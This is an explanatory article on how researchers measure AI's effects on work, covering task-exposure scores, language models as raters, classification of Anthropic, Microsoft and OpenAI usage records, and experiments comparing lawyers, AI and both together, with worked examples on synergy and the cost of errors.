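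Eloundou and colleagues note that Autor's team found a positive correlation between automation and augmentation exposure across occupations, so many occupations get both labels. Patents may also be a poor guide to general-purpose chatbots, because a model can draft contracts even if no one has patented a tool for drafting them. Webb's method puts astronomers and physicists among the most exposed occupations, which might reflect the vocabulary of patents more than the jobs themselves.

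Autor and Neil Thompson ask which tasks AI removes. If it removes the tasks that take little expertise, the remaining work requires more, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls, though employment may grow. The London taxi drivers fit the second case. This approach predicts pay and employment separately, which a single exposure score cannot do. But someone still has to decide which tasks are expert. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also point out that licensing can keep the pool of workers small even after the work gets easier.

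Workers and AI experts use the Human Agency Scale to rate how much human involvement a task needs. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests using it to measure augmentation. The paper reports that workers in this line of research are comfortable with AI handling information but would rather keep interpersonal and organisational work. Workers and experts can disagree without either being wrong, because workers may rate how much involvement is desirable, while experts may rate how much the technology requires.

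Ranjit and colleagues' own survey, in which 202 workers and 197 developers rated 171 tasks, found a related gap in what the two groups favoured in AI that assists with those tasks. Developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems. Workers also associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, so a task with a high exposure score may be one that people would rather keep.

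In *Augmented Human Capital*, Espinal Maya (2026) had a language model score 18,796 O*NET tasks from 0 to 100 on augmentation and, separately, on substitution. The averages were 48.8 and 39.7. Across occupations, the augmentation score correlates at 0.79 with β, which Espinal Maya takes as support for the new index. But β doesn't distinguish augmentation from substitution, so the high correlation could also mean that the model was mostly rating how useful AI is in general.

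### Two occupations with the same average

Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In the "even" occupation, every task scores 0.5. In the "split" occupation, five tasks score 0.9 and five score 0.1. Both have a mean score of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 in the even occupation and 0.4 in the split one. For the first method below, 0.5 counts as E2, 0.9 as E1 and 0.1 as E0.

| Method | Even occupation | Split occupation |
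|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | α = 0, β = 0.5, ζ = 1 | α, β and ζ all 0.5 |
| ILO | Consistent but only moderate exposure, so probably below Gradient 4 | Too varied for Gradient 4; the person keeps about half the tasks |
| IMF adjustment | Assistance if mistakes are serious and supervision is likely, otherwise replacement | The same test, whatever the spread |
| Patents | Automation, augmentation or both, depending on the wording of patents | The same |
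| Autor and Thompson | No clear effect on pay, since AI takes an equal part of every task | Pay rises if AI takes the inexpert half and falls if it takes the expert half |
| Human Agency Scale | Depends on people's answers for each task | The same |

The split occupation is more exposed on Eloundou and colleagues' α version, the two are equal on β, and the even one is more exposed on ζ.

The ILO's method treats variation in task scores as a sign that the job will survive, so the split occupation looks like a case of augmentation. Yet AI could do five of its tasks almost alone, which is automation if the term is defined by who does the task. In the even occupation, a person and AI might share all ten tasks. As with the taxi drivers, the label depends on whether one looks at the job or the task.

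A score of 0.5 can also mean different things in different studies. Eloundou and colleagues give it to tasks that need extra software, while on the ILO's scale it indicates a medium potential for automation. Henseke and colleagues ask models for the probability of each label, so a 0.5 in their index can also reflect the rater's uncertainty.

### How well the measures agree

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether exposure was direct for 80.8% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% if each had assigned the label at random at the rate it actually used. People gave the label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so nearly all of that chance agreement would have been on tasks without it. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. Eloundou and colleagues found closer agreement when they averaged the task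 ratings by occupation.

Measures of exposure can disagree even about whether higher-paid or lower-paid occupations are more exposed. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several measures with median wages across US occupations. The correlation was −0.56 for a 2017 index by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which ranks data entry and telemarketing at the top, and +0.54 for one by Edward Felten and co-authors, which ranks actuaries and budget analysts highly. They differ partly because the older index is about an earlier generation of technology. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, cite a comparison of seven leading measures that found the least agreement about the most exposed occupations, the ones policymakers care about most.

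Averaging several measures can improve predictions. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Across occupations, its scores correlate with β at 0.91 to 0.92, but the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison leaves out tasks that are physically infeasible for AI. The two measures agree on obvious differences, such as roofers being less exposed than accountants, but they agree much less about accountants and lawyers. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one for professional work.

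### Language models as raters

Most recent scores come from language models because having people rate nearly 19,000 tasks is slow and expensive. Henseke and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by giving nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group. The models ranked jobs similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model.

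A headline such as "a third of jobs are highly exposed" may therefore depend mostly on which model did the rating. Ranking occupations by exposure is more reliable, but results based on the ranking can still depend on the model. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations after 2022 whichever model they used, but in one of their analyses of job adverts, the choice of model changed the sign of the result.

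Newer models have not solved this. Lund and colleagues describe a study that gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine thinking with physical work.

Chance also affects the labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label on more than 20% of tasks. But Henseke and colleagues got almost the same ranking when they reran a model at a low temperature. The findings are compatible because averaging smooths out random changes in single labels.

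Averaging ratings across models cannot remove an error that all the models share. The models are trained on much the same text, including much speculation about which jobs AI will take, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the models' ratings may repeat the dominant narratives. If so, nine models could give similar ratings that are all wrong about the work lawyers do.

### How scores age

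Eloundou and colleagues' human raters labelled tasks with the models then available in mind, which did not yet include GPT-4. Researchers still use the 2023 scores in 2026. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models' results on a general index of AI capability have risen by about 26% since then, but there is no simple way to work out from this how many labels would change.

The labels also go out of date as people build the missing software. Many tasks labeled E2 in 2023 needed a model that could browse the web or work in office programs, and AI agents now do both. If every task in the even occupation moved from E2 to E1 for this reason, its β would double from 0.5 to 1 without any change in the work.

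One response is to score the same tasks at successive stages of AI capability. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does this and compares the changes in scores with how many workers in 141 occupations report using generative AI.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga instead split the score into three parts that they expect to change at different speeds: how much reasoning a task takes, how much physical work it involves, and whether rules or professional standards restrict the use of AI. They estimate that 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks with no barrier to AI, and another 19.6% to tasks blocked by professional standards, regulation or the need for a morally responsible person. These restrictions matter a lot for lawyers and doctors, whose professions limit what they may delegate.

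Judgements about what AI can do go out of date quickly, as the paper's cut-off for reasoning shows. It treats "contextual judgment" as something AI can do and "expert synthesis", such as drafting a legal brief, as something it can't. Yet the same paper describes AI's results on research-level mathematics as consistent with the expert level, so the 40.2% figure is probably already too low. Anyone can correct this by moving the cut-off, without rating the tasks again. Rating them all again with three mid-priced models costs under $100.

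### Scoring from evidence

Mouchel and colleagues object that a model asked about a task with no further information answers from its prior beliefs, meaning whatever associations it picked up in training. They propose this procedure:

1. For each task, search about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages on what AI can do in that kind of work.
2. Give the model those passages, together with O*NET survey data on the occupation, such as how much of the work happens face to face and how exact it has to be.
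3. Have the model explain its reasoning and then choose a label.

With this procedure, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. When the new label differed from the one a model gave without evidence, both human and AI judges preferred the new one in over 72% of cases. The scores also moved closer to Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude.

These results are encouraging but not decisive. The AI judges saw the reasoning as well as the label, which may have led them to favour answers backed by sources. News reports can be promotional, and they cover some occupations far more than others. The comparison with Claude is also partly circular, because Anthropic's measure leaves out any task with a 2023 score below 0.5.

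A larger test by the same team in November, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), weakens the case further. Seven models rated 18,796 tasks with and without added context, including the retrieved passages. The context mainly shifted the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. The biggest difference from the 2023 scores came from the weight on tasks that need added software. The team's index, adjusted to fit Claude usage, gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when these tasks get the usual half weight, and more when they get zero. The researchers call the weight "a choice that no data can settle". Anyone could check in a few years how many of these tasks got their software, but the answer would not determine how much the possibility of such software should count today.

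Scores can also take account of local conditions, since the same task can be exposed in one country and not in another. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The study covers robots and rule-based software as well as AI, and classifies exposed tasks by whether the technology would substitute for workers, augment them, or do both about equally. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores, which are the same for every country, in 11 of 12 countries. Adding them to fixed scores improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23. This is good evidence on where technology spreads, but the study did not test whether the technology then replaced workers or helped them.

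The Atlas classifies more tasks as substitution-only than as augmentation-only in every country. Espinal Maya's model, by contrast, rated augmentation higher on average. The difference may come from the Atlas's wider range of technologies or from the wording of the question.

Many tasks may not fit a single label. The Atlas classes roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks as about equally likely to be substituted or augmented. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which builds its exposure scores from Claude usage, found quite similar numbers of automating and augmenting queries for most tasks. It adjusted the scores of only 223 tasks, which leaned strongly towards augmentation. If lawyers hand a contract clause to AI about as often as they work on it with AI, researchers cannot tell from the task description which is happening and have to look at how people use the tool.

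## Classifying records of how AI is used

AI companies store many of the requests people send to their models, along with the answers. Classifying enough of these records can show whether lawyers, for example, hand contract clauses over to AI or work on them with it, at least for the part of the work that happens on screen. The records are private and there are many millions of them, so AI models read them and the companies publish only totals.

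### Five patterns of use

The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude that began in early 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes the method in its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*. In outline:

1. Draw a random sample of a million conversations from one week of the chat product, Claude.ai.
2. Match each conversation to a task in O*NET.
3. Have Claude read the conversation and assign it one of five patterns, or none if nothing fits.
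4. Group the patterns into automation and augmentation, and count them.

The lawyer's requests in the last column are invented.

| Pattern | What the user does | Group | A lawyer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation | Asks for a confidentiality clause and takes it |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back comments as needed | Automation | Asks for the clause, then for a shorter one |
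| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation | Rewrites two sentences and asks Claude to fit the rest around them |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation | Asks how courts have read a certain phrase |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation | Pastes in a clause and asks what is wrong with it |

Only a small difference separates a feedback loop from task iteration. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user had also suggested a new opening line, the conversation might well have counted as iteration.

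Learning is an odd fit for augmentation. In the junior lawyer's week, AI took over the search of legal records, which counted as automation. But if the lawyer did that search by asking Claude which cases were relevant, the conversation would probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation. This affects many conversations, since learning made up 22.4% of chat use in February 2026, according to Stacked Stories, a personal blog that analysed Anthropic's published data.

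### The chat series on one base

The table below gives the split for Claude.ai as a share of all sampled conversations, including those that fit no pattern.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | 3% |

The first three rows are based on *Economic primitives*. In the last row, the augmentation share comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the automation share comes from businessdatasolutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the same Anthropic report. Augmentation was also more common than automation in a sample from March 2025. The series stops in February 2026 because Anthropic used other measures in its June report.

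Some published figures leave out the conversations in the last column, which raises both of the other shares. The February 2026 data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, show the effect for the United Arab Emirates. Of 4,704 conversations, 1,971 were automation, 2,588 were augmentation and 145 were neither:

Augmentation, all conversations = 2,588 / 4,704 = 55.0%

Augmentation, classified conversations only = 2,588 / (1,971 + 2,588) = 56.8%

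The documentation for Anthropic's data, in a copy on Baselight, defines the ready-made automation and augmentation percentages on the second base. The two bases are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) compared 52% augmentation in November 2025 with 57% the previous January, but the 52% includes unclassified conversations and the 57% apparently doesn't. Measured on the same base, the share fell by four points instead of five. The one-point difference is small, but it is as large as the whole change between November and February.

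Changes in the classifier matter more. The most-discussed result in the series is that automation overtook augmentation in August 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, said this was the first report in which that happened, and linked it to a rise in directive conversations from 27% to 39%. But they had also switched to a newer version of Claude to classify the conversations. When they reclassified the August sample with the older version, automation was 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, automation could have been ahead only if more than a tenth of conversations fitted no pattern, and in the published figures about 4% fitted none. So automation very probably overtook augmentation because of the new classifier, although directive use rose with both versions.

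Anthropic changed the classifier again for the November report, and automation fell by four points, as much as the earlier change had added. Anthropic describes the effects of changing the classifier as modest and suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more. That may be right, but a four-point change in this series is too small to attribute to users unless both samples are classified with the same model.

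The directive share can also change because the mix of users changes. In the March 2026 report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. According to businessdatasolutions' summary, 29.4% of the longer-standing users' conversations were directive, against 38.1% of the newer users'. If newer users went from producing 40% of conversations to 60%, the directive share would rise by 1.7 points without anybody changing their habits. A similar shift may have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users.

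Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise in directive use: models were getting better, or people were learning to trust them with whole tasks. If people learn to delegate, experienced users should delegate more than newer ones, but they delegate less. Anthropic acknowledges that this counts against its earlier hypothesis. The evidence isn't conclusive, because early users may have differed from later ones from the start, and the sample excludes people who gave up on Claude.

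Only 45% of the chat conversations in February 2026 were for work. Another 42% were personal, such as questions about sports results or recipes, and 12% were coursework, so the headline split mostly describes use outside professional work. Coding was also moving from the chat product to more automated tools. When heavily delegated work leaves the chat product, the remaining conversations look more collaborative, even if AI is doing more of the work overall.

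### Use by businesses

Firms can connect software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. By November, about three-quarters of API records were automation, and 64% were directive, twice the share in chat.

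They also compared the two channels task by task and found that automation was more common than augmentation for 47% of tasks in chat and 98% of tasks through the API. Many tasks must therefore be mostly shared with the AI in chat but mostly delegated to it through the API.

However, the API figures are likely to overstate automation. Each record is one request and one response, with no link to earlier exchanges. Suppose a lawyer using a drafting tool built on Claude asks for a clause, changes half of it, asks for alternatives to one sentence and then has the tool check the result. In a chat window, this would be one conversation and would probably count as iteration. Through the API, it becomes three separate records, and the first two would look directive. The lawyer's own edits happen inside the tool and don't appear in the records unless the tool sends the edited text back.

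Another weakness is incomplete coverage. The August sample came from customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's direct API use, and direct use excludes firms that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, as PPC Land points out.

*Learning curves* reports that automation in the API data "decreased sharply" in February 2026. This is surprising, since the same report describes coding work as moving from augmentative use in chat to more automated use through the API. PPC Land attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may split a job into many small requests, and a classifier that sees only one request from the middle of the job might mistake the agent's exchanges for a person's collaboration. If so, the fall would be little evidence of a change in what people were doing.

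### What people hand over whole

*Economic primitives* examined the words that describe tasks in each pattern. "Create", "develop" and "draft" are common for directive conversations, "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" for task iteration, and "explain" and "provide" for learning. People seem to delegate the first version and stay involved in improving it. The junior lawyer would then be more likely to delegate a new clause than a revision of an old one, although the words come from summaries of tasks in all fields, not just law.

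Businesses delegate a good deal of routine office work to AI. Office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records. These tasks include sorting emails into categories, drafting replies, processing invoices and arranging meetings. Customer service is also common, including automated support for billing problems. Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share between November and February, as did monitoring financial markets and proposing trades.

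A user can hand over a whole task without handing over many decisions. If someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, Claude does all the work but has little to decide. Anthropic therefore measures AI autonomy separately, by having Claude rate each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the June 2026 report, calculations, translations and short factual answers scored lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, because the user leaves many choices open.

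Stacked Stories calculated the average autonomy for each type of occupation. Legal tasks had the lowest average, 3.15, and computing tasks had one of the highest, 3.50. The blog attributes the low legal figure to lawyers' need for judgement and their liability for mistakes. That is plausible, but many of the people asking Claude legal questions are not lawyers, and a difference of 0.35 on a five-point scale is small.

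Users and Claude both put more effort into better-paid work. In the June report, Anthropic divided work conversations into thirds by the typical wage for the task. Compared with the lowest third, users in the highest third took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic reads this as a sign of augmentation, since users don't do less when Claude does more. But the extra turns could also be corrections, such as repeated explanations of what is wrong with a contract, which users would probably have preferred to avoid.

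### The same output in different products

The June 2026 report also compared Claude Code conversations with conversations in the chat product or Cowork that produced the same kind of output. Cowork does longer tasks with a user's files and is meant for people who don't program. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points on the five-point scale.

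About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they made the same things, and the rest from differences in what they made. Blog posts and articles are the clearest case, because the requests were similar in both groups. The median conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

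Anthropic's most capable class of models was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% in the other group. To check whether this explained the difference, Anthropic compared only sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, and a gap of 0.26 points remained. It concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

This was not an experiment, so differences between the users may explain some of the gap. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding tool is likely to be technical and used to giving complete instructions. Their single prompt could be a page long, or point Claude to a folder of notes and earlier posts that took hours to prepare. Thirteen short requests for a different tone might take less work. The number of rounds measures how often a person stepped in, so researchers need a separate measure of how much the person contributed.

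Even so, the finding makes it harder to use chat records to describe professional work in general. If a firm moved its writers from a chat window to an agent, their work could shift from augmentation to automation in the records within a week, even though the staff and the blog posts stayed the same.

### Asking the users

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 to collect information missing from the records. It invited a random sample of Claude users and, with privacy protections, linked their answers to records of their use between mid-May and early June. For each person, it sampled up to 20 sessions from the chat product, Cowork and Claude Code, and calculated the share classified as directive or feedback loops. Excluding people with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 respondents.

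The heaviest delegators expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but they were more optimistic than other users about its effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding another job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work. They more often reported that AI was raising the market value of their skills. They were about as likely as everyone else to report learning more with AI. Anthropic contrasts this with the common worry that delegation erodes skill, but notes that people can lose skills without realising it.

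The sample limits what one can conclude from this. Computing and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment, and managers made up 23%, against 7% of employment. Only 12% of respondents were women, and the share of women's sessions that were automated was 7.3 points lower than men's in similar occupations. Respondents also had to be using Claude fairly regularly, so the survey would exclude a copywriter who lost their job to AI and cancelled their subscription, or a lawyer who tried Claude twice and stopped using it.

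Optimism may also lead to delegation, because people who are enthusiastic about AI will be more willing to hand it whole tasks. When Anthropic controlled for how long people had been using Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm, the result barely changed. But this check is weak, since many people sign up early because their job requires it.

Each person's score also contains a good deal of random error. If someone delegates 45% of the time and Anthropic samples 20 of their sessions, the measured share will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, or about 22 with five sessions. Such error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so it probably doesn't explain the optimism, but it makes individual scores unreliable.

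The survey is more useful for checking other measures. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's records showed it doing in their occupation. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers concerned judgement and knowledge of the situation. These answers fit the idea that AI substitutes more easily for junior workers, although experienced workers may also overestimate how hard their work is to copy.

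### Other companies' categories

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) instead gave each of 200,000 Copilot conversations two sets of labels from O*NET's list of work activities, one for the user's goal and one for the AI's action. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no activity in common.

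Microsoft's scheme classifies the user's goal and the AI's own action separately, so it doesn't have to label a whole conversation as automation or augmentation. One conversation can therefore involve two occupations. When a lawyer asks Copilot to explain a tax rule, it assists with legal work and does something a tax adviser might otherwise have done. Anthropic's scheme would record this as learning and omit the tax adviser's work. The weakness of Microsoft's scheme is that "performs" covers everything from a rough suggestion to a finished document. Tomlinson and colleagues also warn against inferring that jobs with many AI-performed activities will disappear, since the records don't show how businesses respond.

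OpenAI's scheme is simpler. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted individual messages by whether the user was asking for information or advice, telling ChatGPT to do something, or just expressing a thought or feeling. About 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Among work messages, about 56% were doing.

The split between asking and doing doesn't closely match the split between augmentation and automation. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. These count as doing, even though the user may have written most of the text. The units also differ, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. A lawyer who sends 13 messages about a clause adds one conversation to Anthropic's total, the same as a lawyer who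 sends one message, but adds 13 messages to OpenAI's.

Here is how the schemes would probably treat four requests from the junior lawyer:

| Request | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a clause | Automation | User and AI both draft | Doing |
| Draft a clause, then shorten it twice | Automation | User and AI both draft | Doing, three messages |
| Find mistakes in my clause | Augmentation | User drafts, AI reviews | Asking or doing |
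| Explain a legal term | Augmentation | User researches, AI explains | Asking |

So if one company reports 53% augmentation and another reports 49% asking, the figures may be close by coincidence. A fair comparison would require running both classifiers on the same conversations. The companies' records are private, so outsiders can do this only with public chats. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matches publicly available chats to O*NET tasks to replicate the AI companies' studies. Anyone can check the labels, but people who let researchers publish their chats may differ from other users. Few lawyers, for example, could publish a chat about a client's contract.

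### Moving one category

The placement of a single pattern can decide which side is ahead. An April 2026 paper that uses categories like Anthropic's reports 78.7% augmentation. Unlike Anthropic, it counts feedback loops as augmentation, and they make up 32.5% of its total. Moving them to the other side gives:

78.7% − 32.5% = 46.2%

This subtraction turns a large majority for augmentation into a minority, but it is valid only if both percentages have the same base. If that base is classified conversations, automation rises from 21.3% to 53.8%. If it also includes conversations that fit no pattern, some of the 21.3% is neither augmentation nor automation, and automation's share is between 32.5% and 53.8%. Augmentation falls below half in both cases, but automation is certain to have a majority only in the first.

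Moving the category corrects one error, but the resulting 46% is still not comparable with Anthropic's 53%. Feedback loops were about 12% of Claude conversations in February 2026, so a share of 32.5% suggests different users or a classifier that defines feedback loops differently.

The paper's choice is defensible, because a person who reads a draft, notices that it is too long and sends it back has contributed some judgement. If augmentation is defined as shared work, that contribution counts only if it is a real part of the task. The same category could include both "The indemnity conflicts with clause 9", which probably is a real part of the task, and "Make it more casual", which probably isn't.

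One can do the same exercise with Anthropic's own figures for February 2026, which gives a sense of how much depends on definitions:

| What counts as augmentation | Share of chat conversations |
|---|---|
| Iteration, learning, validation and feedback loops | about 65% |
| Iteration, learning and validation (Anthropic's definition) | 53% |
| Iteration and validation only | about 31% |
| Tasks the user could not have done without AI | about 12% |

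The bottom row comes from a separate question, in which Claude judges whether the user could have done the task alone. This comes close to the capability definition in *The Turing Trap* but doesn't match it exactly, because a task that is beyond this user may be easy for a professional. All four rows describe the same week of conversations, and the gap between the highest and lowest shares is far wider than any change Anthropic has reported over time. When employment studies use these shares to sort occupations, the sorting depends on which row they choose.

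### What a conversation leaves out

A record runs from the user's first request to the last reply, so it doesn't show who checked the result afterward. Suppose one lawyer asks for a contract in a single prompt, then spends two hours comparing it with the client's instructions and rewriting the weak clauses. Another goes through 13 rounds with Claude, accepts every suggestion and sends the contract out unread. The first conversation counts as automation and the second as augmentation, but the labels should probably be reversed if they are meant to reflect who did the work.

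It also leaves out what happened to the output. The lawyer may have filed the contract, thrown it away or used one sentence of it. Anthropic has Claude estimate whether each conversation succeeded. For November 2025, Claude rated 67% of chats and 49% of API records as successful. For newer measures like this one, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of a human researcher on a small set of transcripts, and it describes the results as right in direction but not exact. A conversation can also look successful even if a partner later rejects the contract.

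The records also don't reliably identify the user's occupation. Anthropic matches each conversation to an occupation's task without knowing the user's job, so a tenant who asks about a lease can add to the count for lawyers. In the survey, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Managers were probably using Claude for writing, analysis or coding, which Anthropic matches to other occupations. A firm with access to its own staff's records could avoid this problem because it would know each user's job.

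A smaller problem is that data on rare tasks can be incomplete. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds any group with fewer than 15 conversations. In the February 2026 data for Andorra, 16 of 74 conversations have no published pattern, presumably because each missing pattern fell below that limit. The same can happen with an uncommon professional task. Augmentation is more likely to be withheld than automation because it is split into three patterns instead of two, and one of the three, validation, is usually the smallest of all.

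Even a perfect classifier could not show whether anyone's job had changed. In Anthropic's example, a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving lectures, but the teacher may have used Claude to prepare and then lectured for just as long as before. Anthropic thinks AI is more likely to replace work people used to do in data entry, though this is a judgement about the occupation and is not recorded in the transcript.

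## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

Usage records show how a lawyer and an AI system divided a task, but not whether the lawyer's part improved the result, which an experiment can test. In the usual design, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. If the group with AI does better, that doesn't establish that AI augments the work, because the design doesn't test how well AI does alone.

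That conclusion can be wrong in two ways. Some people in the AI group may have done almost nothing, because someone who pastes the assignment into a chatbot and hands in the reply still counts as working with AI. Others may have worked hard and made the AI's draft worse. In both cases, an employer could take the person off the task without losing quality. Researchers can't detect this with only two groups, so they need a third in which AI does the task alone.

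### The third group

Suppose a law firm tests contract drafting. Each group drafts 100 contracts, and a partner who doesn't know who drafted what counts the usable ones. The figures are invented.

| Who drafts | Usable contracts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Lawyer with AI | 76 |

Researchers can measure how much better a lawyer does with AI than without it, which is the gain over the person alone. They can also test for synergy, which means that the lawyer and AI together do better than either does alone.

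Gain over the person alone = 76 − 70 = 6

Synergy = 76 − max(70, 80) = −4

The lawyer gains from AI, but there is no synergy, and an employer who looked only at quality would choose the AI alone. If AI alone had produced 60 usable contracts, the same 76 would have been a synergy of 6 and a good reason to keep lawyers on the task. A trial that compared only lawyers without AI and lawyers with AI would produce the same result in both cases, 70 against 76.

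Researchers can also use the third group to detect a step towards automation before it happens. If the firm repeats the trial every year, and AI alone goes from 60 to 72 to 80 while the other two results stay the same, the lawyer's contribution beyond the AI's own work falls from 16 contracts to 4 and then to −4. The gain over the lawyer alone stays at 6 throughout. Raisch and Krakowski's theory predicts that firms will take people off a task at about the time their contribution falls this far.

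A lawyer who revises AI drafts can end up with fewer good contracts than the AI produced alone. Say AI drafts 100 contracts, and 80 are good. If the lawyer repairs 4 of the 20 bad drafts but spoils 8 of the 80 good ones, 76 good contracts remain. Synergy in this setup requires the lawyer to repair more drafts than they spoil. The possible gain is large, because if the lawyer's failures (30% of contracts) and the AI's (20%) were unrelated, both would fail on only 6%, and a firm that could always pick the better draft would have 94 good contracts. The real maximum would be lower, since some contracts are hard for everyone.

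"AI alone" needs a careful definition too, because a person still has to write the request, decide how many attempts to allow and choose which one to keep. If an expert spends an hour on the instructions, the trial should count that hour.

### Costs, errors and liability

An employer also considers cost. Suppose a lawyer's hour costs the firm $80, a contract takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it, and the AI costs $2 per contract. AI alone is then cheaper as well as better. If every faulty contract did the same damage, AI alone would remain the best choice however large that damage was.

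The choice can reverse if AI makes worse mistakes than people do. Suppose most faults are ordinary ones that cost $100 to put right, but a few are serious, such as a missing limit on the client's liability, and cost S dollars each. When AI works alone, 5 contracts in 100 have a serious fault. When a lawyer is involved, with or without AI, only 1 does. The expected cost per contract is the cost of drafting plus the cost of faults:

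- **Lawyer alone:** 80 + 0.29 × 100 + 0.01 × S = 109 + 0.01 × S
- **AI alone:** 2 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × S = 17 + 0.05 × S
- **Lawyer with AI:** 42 + 0.23 × 100 + 0.01 × S = 65 + 0.01 × S

| Cost of a serious fault | Lawyer alone | AI alone | Lawyer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $114 | $42 | $70 |
| $1,200 | $121 | $77 | $77 |
| $5,000 | $159 | $267 | $115 |

If a serious fault costs less than $1,200, the firm should let AI draft alone. Above that, it should keep the lawyer involved, even though the lawyer lowers the share of usable contracts. Liability can change the decision when the two options cost nearly the same. At $1,000 per serious fault, AI alone is cheaper by $8 a contract, but if the firm's insurer charged $10 extra for each contract that no lawyer had reviewed, the lawyer with AI would be cheaper by $2.

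This protection may not last. If better models turned half of the serious faults into ordinary ones, the break-even point would rise from $1,200 to about $3,000. The protection also depends on the lawyer catching serious faults, and a lawyer who approves drafts unread would add $40 to the cost without catching any. Average quality alone would not show these effects, so a trial should also record the number and kinds of mistakes in each group.

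### What 420 papers add up to

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The largest on this question, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. Each effect size measures the difference between two groups on one outcome. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear.

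The experiments measure outcomes as different as diagnostic accuracy and the time it takes to write an essay. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

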